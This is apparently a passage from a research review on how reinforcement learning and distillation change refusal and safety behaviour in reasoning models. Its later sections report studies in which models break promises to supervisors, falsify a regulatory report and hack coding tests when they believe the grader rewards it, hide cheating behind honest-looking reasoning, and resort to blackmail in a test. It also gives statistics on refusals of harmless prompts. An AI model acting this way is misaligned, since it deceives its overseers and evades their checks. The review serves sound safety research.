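| The four mathematics models of Song and colleagues | A reward that favors answering |
| The 32-billion-parameter run of Cho and colleagues | Probably a real effect of RL |
| The 1-billion-parameter models of Lu and colleagues | A real effect of RL |

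Phi-4-mini-reasoning and the two Qwen3 models in the audit are hard to group. Microsoft trained Phi-4-mini-reasoning with both SFT and RL, and the audit's baseline is unsuitable for the Qwen3 models.

The reward that made Song and colleagues' models decline questions less often never scored "I don't know" above a wrong guess. Developers can change a reward that favors answering in this way. The audit does not clearly show the same effect. Its GRPO models declined fewer questions about recent news than the chat models did, but DeepScaleR's drop came entirely before RL, and the two Qwen3 models moved in opposite directions, one up by 8.3 points and the other down by 3.5.

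The safety losses in the last two rows of the table are harder to attribute to something other than RL, because RL began directly from a model trained to refuse, with no trace-SFT stage and no harmful training data. Refusals fell or harmful answers rose by about 6 to 17 points, and DeepScaleR's safety fell by a similar amount on the two attack tests.

These effects are much smaller than the rise from under 5% to over 60% that Yong and Bach measured, but the RL runs that produced them also taught the models much less. Turning a chat model into a strong reasoning model by RL alone could reduce safety considerably more.

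## Distillation on the model's own outputs

Like RLVR, on-policy distillation trains a model on its own text, but it replaces the reward with a teacher. It can therefore help show whether the reward or the use of the model's own text protects earlier abilities.

### How on-policy distillation works

One update has three steps:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads that answer and, at every token, computes the probability it would give to each possible next token.
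3. The update moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's at all of those positions.

The usual loss is a KL divergence between the two models, added up along the student's answer:

loss = Σ KL(teacher's next-token probabilities ‖ student's next-token probabilities)

Some versions swap the two or average both directions. In self-distillation methods such as SDPO, the teacher is a copy of the student with extra text in its prompt, which here is an instruction to refuse.

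Suppose the student starts its reply to a harmful request with "Sure" 60% of the time and with "I", as in "I cannot help", 40% of the time. The copy with the refusal instruction starts with "Sure" 5% of the time and "I" 95% of the time. The KL at that position is 0.70, so the update pushes the student strongly toward "I". Where the two models assign the same probabilities, the KL is zero and that position adds nothing to the update.

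SFT can change the student's preferences even when the stored answers are the model's own. Suppose the student gives each of two harmless openings a probability of 0.5, and the stored answer uses one of them. SFT then adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the loss and pushes the student toward that opening. Distillation from a teacher with the same probabilities would not push the student toward either one.

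| Method | Who writes the training text | What the model learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Trace SFT | Usually a stronger model | The stored tokens |
| SFT on stored self-written answers | The starting model | The stored tokens |
| On-policy distillation | The current model | A teacher's probabilities at every token |
| RLVR | The current model | One reward per answer |

GRPO also gets no signal from a group whose answers all earn the same reward. In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that if a model answers a harmful prompt safely 5% of the time, only 34% of groups of eight contain both safe and unsafe answers. In their own GRPO runs, about half the groups were entirely unsafe. A teacher still supplies a signal for such groups, but a signal at every token can also do more damage, as it did in SDPO.

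### The safety tax

Most experiments that combine on-policy distillation with safety measure how much reasoning ability a model loses in safety training, rather than how much safety behavior it loses in other training. Researchers start with a reasoning model that often complies with harmful requests and teach it to refuse. They call the resulting loss of reasoning ability the safety tax, after a 2025 paper by Huang and colleagues.

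In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) reran Huang's method, which trains a model by SFT on refusals preceded by a short fixed thought. Qwen3-0.6B's average reasoning score fell from 45.0% to 40.6%, and the model refused 83.6% of a set of harmless prompts. But the same method raised Qwen3-8B's reasoning score from 76.1% to 78.0%. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), fine-tuning on an outside teacher's refusals lowered the reasoning scores of all three student models and made them easier to jailbreak.

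The reverse case, in which a model learns to refuse and may lose reasoning ability, is a fair test of the mechanism because the theory does not depend on which ability is new and which is old. If training on its own text keeps a model close to its starting point, a model that learns to refuse this way should lose less reasoning ability than one that learns from outside examples. But this case cannot show whether models forget refusals as they forget other abilities, because the model is learning to refuse.

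### A comparison on five reasoning models

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, tested a method called OPSA. The teacher is a frozen copy of the model, given one instruction to refuse harmful prompts and another to help with harmless ones. They compared OPSA with two kinds of SFT on prompts from the same source, the public safety dataset SafeChain. One trained on answers from a larger DeepSeek model. The other, Lee and colleagues' ThinkSafe, trained on answers the starting model had written in advance, with a refusal instruction added to the harmful prompts.

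They trained three Qwen3 models and two models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows averages over the five models. The safety score is 100 minus the average of five failure rates, three for harmful answers and two for refusing harmless prompts. The reasoning score is the average over tests of mathematics, science and programming.

| Training | Safety score | Reasoning score |
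|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 67.2 | 68.3 |
| SFT on an outside teacher's answers | 74.5 | 63.8 |
| SFT on the model's own stored answers (ThinkSafe) | 85.7 | 64.8 |
| On-policy self-distillation (OPSA) | 89.7 | 67.9 |

Reasoning scores fell by 4.5 points with the outside teacher, 3.5 with the model's own stored answers and 0.4 with OPSA. Most of the improvement therefore came from switching from stored answers to OPSA. This pattern resembles the earlier finding that Self-SFT forgot far more than GRPO. OPSA's safety gain over ThinkSafe was largest on small models, at 8.9 points for the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5.5 for Qwen3-0.6B, compared with 0.3 for Qwen3-8B.

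Much of OPSA's reasoning advantage over ThinkSafe comes from one programming test, HumanEval, where it led by an average of 8.7 points. The gaps on the two mathematics tests were 0.9 and 1.5 points. HumanEval has only 164 problems, and Fu and colleagues scored one answer per problem from models trained with a single random seed.

OPSA and ThinkSafe differ in more than their source of text. OPSA learns from full probabilities instead of stored tokens, and only its teacher receives the instruction to be helpful. Comparing the two therefore does not isolate the effect of on-policy sampling.

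The teacher's instruction also had a large effect. Fu and colleagues measured the "teacher flip rate", which is how often an instruction turned the frozen model's unsafe answer into a safe one. On Qwen3-0.6B, a weak instruction (11% flip rate) led to a safety score of 64.2 after training, and a strong one (77.5%) led to 84.4. That difference is several times the gap between OPSA and ThinkSafe on the same model.

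### Where the updates fall

To see which tokens carry the safety signal, Fu and colleagues compared the refusing teacher with the untrained Qwen3-0.6B on 500 of the model's own answers to harmful prompts. The KL divergence between them peaked within the first 10 tokens and faded after about the 30th. It was especially high at formatting marks and words that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure", "Here" and "Certainly". After ThinkSafe training, a substantial gap to the teacher remained, including in the opening tokens, where the gap was much smaller after OPSA.

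OPSA trains the model to reduce this gap to the same teacher, so a smaller gap partly follows from the training objective. Attacks that force the model to begin with a harmful opening are a more independent test. On the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, they succeeded 14.3% of the time after ThinkSafe and 3.6% after OPSA. On the two larger Qwen3 models, they never succeeded after OPSA. But OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models against PAIR, an attack that keeps rewriting its prompt in response to the model's answers.

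*EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found the signal even more concentrated. About 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the KL between teacher and student, and over half of the KL in those tokens came from changes unrelated to safety, such as punctuation and wording. Training Qwen3-1.7B on only about seven safety-related tokens per example made it slightly safer and slightly better at reasoning than training it with OPSA. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) limited on-policy distillation to 50 vocabulary tokens associated with refusing. With 100 harmful prompts, this cut Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average rate of harmful answers from 4.6% to 1.5% without lowering its average score on general abilities. Both results strengthen the earlier doubt about using total KL to track refusals.

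### When stored answers are enough

ThinkSafe rests on the same theory as on-policy RL. Lee and colleagues prove a version of Shenfeld and colleagues' lemma with safe answers in place of right ones, so a model's own safe answers are the always-safe target closest to the original model. These answers are hard to collect from a model that usually complies with harmful requests, because it writes few refusals. Lee and colleagues tried keeping only prompts on which all five sampled answers were safe. A prompt that the model handles safely half the time passes that filter 3% of the time, so the data consisted mostly of prompts the model already handled safely, and training on it made Qwen3-8B no safer. The refusal instruction solves this problem, but the resulting target is somewhat further from the original model.

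They then compared ThinkSafe with two on-policy methods on Qwen3-0.6B. They measured safety failures as the average of three harmful-response rates and one rate of refusing harmless prompts.

| Training | Safety failures | Reasoning score | Hours, including data generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 48.2% | 45.0% | – |
| GRPO with a safety reward | 37.0% | 45.7% | 21.3 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 28.9% | 45.7% | 37.2 |
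| ThinkSafe | 29.7% | 44.0% | 3.1 |
| ThinkSafe + KL | 26.4% | 45.5% | 3.5 |

ThinkSafe was clearly safer than GRPO and took about a seventh of the time. It was not safer than on-policy self-distillation, although the paper's introduction says it was. Only the KL variant had fewer safety failures than that method. ThinkSafe also reasoned slightly worse than both GRPO and on-policy self-distillation.

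On harmless prompts, the KL variant trains the model to match the starting model's full next-token probabilities along stored answers, instead of copying the tokens. This closed 1.5 points of the 1.7-point reasoning gap between ThinkSafe and the on-policy methods. The result comes from one very small model, but it suggests that some of OPSA's advantage comes from its full-probability targets and does not require newly generated text. It also fits the drift account, since the added term directly penalizes movement away from the starting model on harmless prompts.

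Lee and colleagues also trained more gently than Fu and colleagues, using LoRA instead of updating all the weights. ThinkSafe lowered Qwen3-0.6B's MATH500 score by one point in Lee's runs and by 13 in Fu's. But the model's harmful-response rate on HarmBench fell only to 40% in Lee's runs, compared with 8% in Fu's. The smaller drop in math score came with a much smaller safety gain, so the problem of unequal gains applies here too.

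### Later comparisons

Liu and colleagues retested these methods on Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B and a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. The table averages the three.

| Training | Safe answers to harmful prompts | Harmless prompts refused | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.0% | 0.9% | 68.0% |
| SFT on an outside teacher's answers (STAR-1) | 91.0% | 21.7% | 65.4% |
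| ThinkSafe | 81.0% | 3.2% | 66.4% |
| GRPO | 88.1% | 9.7% | 65.9% |
| OPSA | 92.9% | 9.9% | 66.4% |

OPSA was safer than ThinkSafe but refused three times as many harmless prompts, and the two reduced reasoning ability equally on average. On Qwen3-1.7B, the one model that both groups tested, Fu and colleagues had found that OPSA scored 4.2 points higher on reasoning, while Liu and colleagues found that it scored 0.3 points lower. Training on an outside teacher's answers reduced reasoning ability the most, but only by about a point more than methods that use the model's own text.

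Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, compared RL with SFT on the prompts of STAR-1, a set of about 1,000 safety examples with reasoning written by a stronger model. RL used REINFORCE++ and a reward model. On a distilled 7-billion-parameter model, the refusal rate on AIR-Bench, a set of risky requests, rose from 26% to 59% with SFT and to 66% with RL. Average accuracy on four reasoning tests was 54.5% both before training and after SFT, and 55.9% after RL. Results were similar on Qwen3-8B, where RL scored 0.4 points higher than SFT on reasoning.

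The choice of SFT data made a much larger difference. Qwen3-8B averaged 68.1% on the same reasoning tests after SFT on STAR-1, but 59.9% after SFT on another safety dataset, R2D-R1. Jia and colleagues changed both the source of the text and the training signal when they switched to RL, so the small advantage cannot be attributed to either one alone.

On-policy training does not reliably avoid the loss of reasoning ability, either. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that GRPO with a safety reward lowered the reasoning score of a distilled 8-billion-parameter model from 67.7% to 63.3%. They reported 67.6% for ThinkSafe, but that figure matches the one Lee and colleagues reported, so it probably did not come from a new run.

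*Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) provides the comparison that best isolates the source of the training text. It distilled a safety-trained teacher into a student of the same size, 1.7 billion parameters, using text written by either the student or the teacher. Training on the student's text (on-policy) transferred more of the teacher's resistance to attacks and largely preserved the student's general abilities. Training on the teacher's text (off-policy) could leave the student less robust than ordinary safety training would. This is good evidence that a student learns safety better from its own text, but weaker evidence about forgetting.

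### The missing test

No published experiment appears to have taught a chat model harmless reasoning by on-policy distillation and then measured its refusals of harmful requests. The nearest is a July 2026 study by the AI company CTGT. According to Penligent's *AI Model Distillation Safety*, CTGT taught OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B quantitative finance by training it on about 100 tokens of its own text after each hint from DeepSeek V4 Flash. GPT-OSS-120B did not start avoiding politically sensitive questions as the DeepSeek model does, but CTGT did not test refusals of harmful requests.

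Ruellan (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, measured safety while training Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on harmless tasks such as code generation. Distillation largely prevented the loss of safety. It cut the success rate of harmful requests by an average of 5.4 points but raised refusals of harmless prompts by 5.1. However, Ruellan taught the tasks with ordinary fine-tuning and added distillation only as a safeguard.

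If training on its own text is what protects a model, on-policy distillation of reasoning should remove fewer refusals than SFT on the same teacher's traces for the same gain in reasoning, and perhaps about as few as RLVR. If the loss depends instead on how far the model drifts, distillation may protect it less. RLVR reinforces answers the student already gives, whereas distillation pulls the student toward the teacher's probabilities, as SFT on the teacher's traces also does. A student that learned to reason just like an outside teacher would have drifted about as far with either distillation or SFT, and could lose about as many refusals.

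*Fast and Effective On-Policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) reports that the training signal is strongest early in the student's reasoning. This adds to the risk because a chat model's first few tokens often determine whether it refuses. A direct test would train copies of one safety-trained chat model with the same teacher, loss and mathematics problems, changing only whether the student or the teacher writes the text. An RLVR run from the same checkpoint would then show whether the reward further affects refusals.

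## Long reinforcement learning runs at the large laboratories

Most of the models in these experiments have at most 32 billion parameters, and most of the RL runs were short and covered one kind of problem. Commercial laboratories run RL for much longer on much larger models and mix many kinds of task. They may also reward safe behavior directly, which can restore refusals that the rest of the training weakens.

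### Gemini with and without the later training

In 2026 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind compared two commercial models with versions of themselves that had skipped RL. The team took Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash as they stood after pretraining and gave them SFT on Gemini's usual mixture of examples. It then ran these SFT-only models and the production versions on the same tests:

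- harmful prompts, and harmless prompts that look harmful, to measure unsafe answers and needless refusals
- dilemmas in which an automatic rater judged whether the model made the wrong decision, and whether it realized that it was in a test
- a programming task in which the model had to speed up an algorithm and could cheat the script that timed it
- 50,000 random, anonymized prompts from real users, with automatic raters looking for a list of behaviors in the replies

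The SFT-only and production models scored similarly on all the evaluations. This surprised the team, which concluded that pretraining and SFT together cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant behavior.

The result fits the prediction that RL removes few of a model's refusals. If RL had removed many, Gemini's production models should have answered more harmful prompts than the SFT-only ones. But the comparison shows only the combined effect of everything that came after SFT. Suppose that RL on math and programming raised the rate of unsafe answers from 2% to 10%, and that RL with a safety reward then brought it back to 2%. The production model would have the same rate as the SFT-only model, even though the first stage of RL had made the model much less safe.

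Laboratories do use RL to improve behavior. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic found that a fault it calls biased reasoning had become less common across its production models, and hypothesized that updated RL and alignment training environments were responsible. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reports that OpenAI improved its model's scores on several alignment benchmarks by rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios. Samyani and Jozdien reproduced the main result on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B but got much weaker effects on other models.

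The Gemini comparison also doesn't test the half of the prediction about trace SFT. The models went straight from pretraining into SFT, so they had few trained refusals to lose, and the SFT data taught them to refuse. The prediction is about training an already safe model on reasoning traces. To test the ranking, the team would need a third version that starts from the SFT-only model and learns from traces until it reasons as well as the production model. The team limits its claim to Gemini and notes that future versions may differ.

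Models trained only with SFT can also carry the effects of RL, because another model usually writes the SFT answers and may itself have been trained with RL. In a follow-up, the same team at Google DeepMind trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the SFT data of the open Olmo 3 models, changing only which model wrote the answers. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them, the trained model often doubted that the year was 2026, and it resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. These behaviors largely disappeared when the model was trained on Olmo's original answers, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1.

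The student's confusion about dates hardly changed when the team filtered out the 734 prompts on which either set of answers mentioned a date, but replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with Olmo's removed it. A habit that a teacher learned through RL could therefore reach an SFT-only model even through filtered data, and the Gemini comparison would then make the habit look like an effect of SFT. Trace SFT carries the same risk.

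### A long run without safety training

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examined four checkpoints taken during the production-scale RL run behind OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training, so no safety reward could hide the effects of the other training.

They were looking for reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. (The grader is the program or model that scores answers in RL.) A reward-seeking model and one that does what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. To separate them, Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed:

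1. They wrote thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, stating that the grader prefers one habit and that users or OpenAI's leaders prefer the opposite.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of the checkpoint on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each showed the habit.

gap = rate of the habit when only the grader prefers it − rate when only the other party prefers it

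A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the other party's. For neutral habits, such as using single or double quotation marks in code, the average gap over 14 coding tests grew from early to late checkpoints whenever the grader was one of the two parties. It changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between users and either OpenAI's leaders or EU law. The gap grew markedly on two of the four main tests, and results were mixed on the other two.

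Honesty followed the same pattern. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could finish the task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the RL run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the RL run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

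The late checkpoint broke the promise at close to the 87% rate even before it read any documents. But it kept the promise 91% of the time when it believed that the grader wanted honesty, so RL seems to have changed what the model's honesty depended on, rather than simply making it less honest than the early checkpoint. The gap also widened on a second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report.

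These tests do not measure refusals, but their results make refusal measurements harder to interpret. A model that has learned to do what its grader rewards might refuse harmful requests for the same reason that it keeps promises. Its harmful-response rate on a benchmark would then stay low as long as it treated the benchmark as graded.

The evidence comes from a single run of one model family, and mostly from short programming tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, whose developers published checkpoints from before and after RLVR. vigji did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, but Højmark and colleagues warn that a null result on a new model could also occur because the documents failed to change the model's beliefs.

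### Why varied training can favor pleasing the grader

RL can spread a habit that the reward never mentions. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation that the geneticist George Price introduced for natural selection. Let s be 1 if an answer shows some trait and 0 if it does not, and let ω be the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. Then

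change in the trait's frequency = Cov(ω, s)

Cho and colleagues derived this covariance condition for the best possible model, and here it applies to every step of a real run. Suppose 20% of a model's answers include an attempt to guess what the grader checks, and these answers earn slightly more reward. An update makes each of them 1.2 times as likely and every other answer 0.95 times as likely. The trait's frequency rises from 20% to 24%, which matches the covariance of 0.04. If the ratio between the two multipliers stayed the same, the trait would reach 72% after ten updates.

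Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint from the user. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the hints in training were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in the final test. It did not learn this habit when the hints were right 10% or 25% of the time. The questions had four options, so 25% is no better than random guessing. The equation's estimate of the change was within about 3 points of the measured change in every condition.

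The equation can't predict changes, since ω is known only after the update, but it could help a developer track refusals through a long run. If the test set is harmful prompts and the trait is refusal, the developer can use it to calculate the change in the refusal rate between two successive checkpoints from the probabilities they assign to the same answers.

The variety of training tasks matters because a habit becomes more common only on tasks where it earns reward. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by the safety laboratory Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

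Training on varied tasks can favor reward-seeking over narrow tricks. Suppose a run makes 1,000 updates, and each update multiplies the odds of any habit that raises reward on its task by 1.01. If every update is on the same kind of task, a trick that works only on that kind gains from all 1,000 updates, and its odds grow about 21,000-fold. If the updates are spread evenly over ten kinds of task, the trick gains from only 100 of them, and its odds grow 2.7-fold. Working out what the grader rewards helps on all ten kinds, so the odds of that habit still grow about 21,000-fold. *Physics of RL*, a post about a similar toy model, reports that enough variety in training lets reward-seeking dominate even when it starts out very rare.

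Such models also suggest why the SFT stage could matter so much for Gemini. Geodesic, a research group, uses its own toy model to illustrate "rich-get-richer dynamics" in RL, where behavior that is already common tends to gain the most. On that view, a model that starts RL with firm refusals and little focus on its grader is more likely to finish that way.

### When the reward pays for cheating

Reward hacking means earning a reward through a flaw in the scoring, for example by making a test program report success without solving the problem. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) found that models that learned such hacks in the company's production coding environments also misbehaved on unrelated tests, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

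In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. They left three known hacks open in a set of programming tasks and rewarded the models mainly for passing the tests. In one version, they described the hacks in the prompt and asked the models not to use them. All four models learned to hack anyway under most settings of the KL penalty.

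A stronger penalty slowed the hacking but usually did not stop it, probably because the penalty was still small compared with the reward. At a weight of 0.02, the largest that Golechha and colleagues tried on all four models, a model that went from hacking 1% of the time to hacking every time would lose about 0.09 to the penalty, while passing the tests earned a reward of 4.

In two runs that differed only in the strength of the KL penalty, the model trained with the stronger penalty hacked about as often but hid it more often, writing out an honest attempt in its reasoning and then cheating in its answer. Golechha and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from this because they did not repeat the runs. If the result holds up, a KL penalty can keep a model's text close to the original model's while its actions change.

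Wider misalignment was much less consistent than hacking. In another version of the experiment, the models learned about the hacks from synthetic documents, and the prompt did not mention them. Both Olmo models learned to hack and gave misaligned answers in 6% to 13% of cases, averaged across the tests. Most of this misalignment came from a single test, Frame Colleague, on which one run reached 65%. The two GPT-OSS models did not learn to hack in this version. Training on the documents had made two of the four models more misaligned before RL began, so RL did not cause all of the misalignment.

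### Forgetting refusals and learning to misbehave

A model can become less safe by losing a good behavior or by gaining a bad one. A model that refuses fewer harmful requests after RL on mathematics has forgotten a behavior, since nothing in the reward favors harmful answers. Hacking tests, by contrast, is a new behavior that the reward reinforces. The argument that RL stays close to the starting model applies only to forgetting, not to behaviors the reward teaches.

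Shenfeld and colleagues' lemma makes this concrete if we take "right" to mean "rewarded". Suppose a model solves a programming problem honestly in 10% of its attempts, cheats the tests in 1%, and fails in the rest. The closest model that always earns the reward keeps the honest solutions and the cheats in their original proportions, so it cheats 9% of the time. If the problem is harder and the model solves it honestly in only 0.1% of attempts but still cheats in 1%, the closest always-rewarded model cheats 91% of the time. On-policy sampling doesn't prevent this, because the cheating answers come from the model itself.

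The example also suggests that training on hard problems is riskier than training on easy ones. Golechha and colleagues removed the easy problems from their training set to make training more efficient, which left fewer honest solutions for RL to reinforce. A laboratory that trains a strong model on the hardest available tasks may create the same conditions, unless its scoring programs are very difficult to exploit.

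Emergent misalignment is harder to classify because it appears on prompts outside the training set, as forgetting does, but seems to follow from what the model learned. Running the same RL with the hacks disabled can separate forgetting from the effects of learning to hack, because any harm that remains cannot come from hacking. Golechha and colleagues included such runs, and their 7-billion-parameter Olmo model still drifted slightly toward misalignment. Their tests did not cover refusals of harmful requests. Testing models from both kinds of run on harmful prompts would show how many refusals a model loses to RL itself, and how many more it loses when the reward can be hacked.
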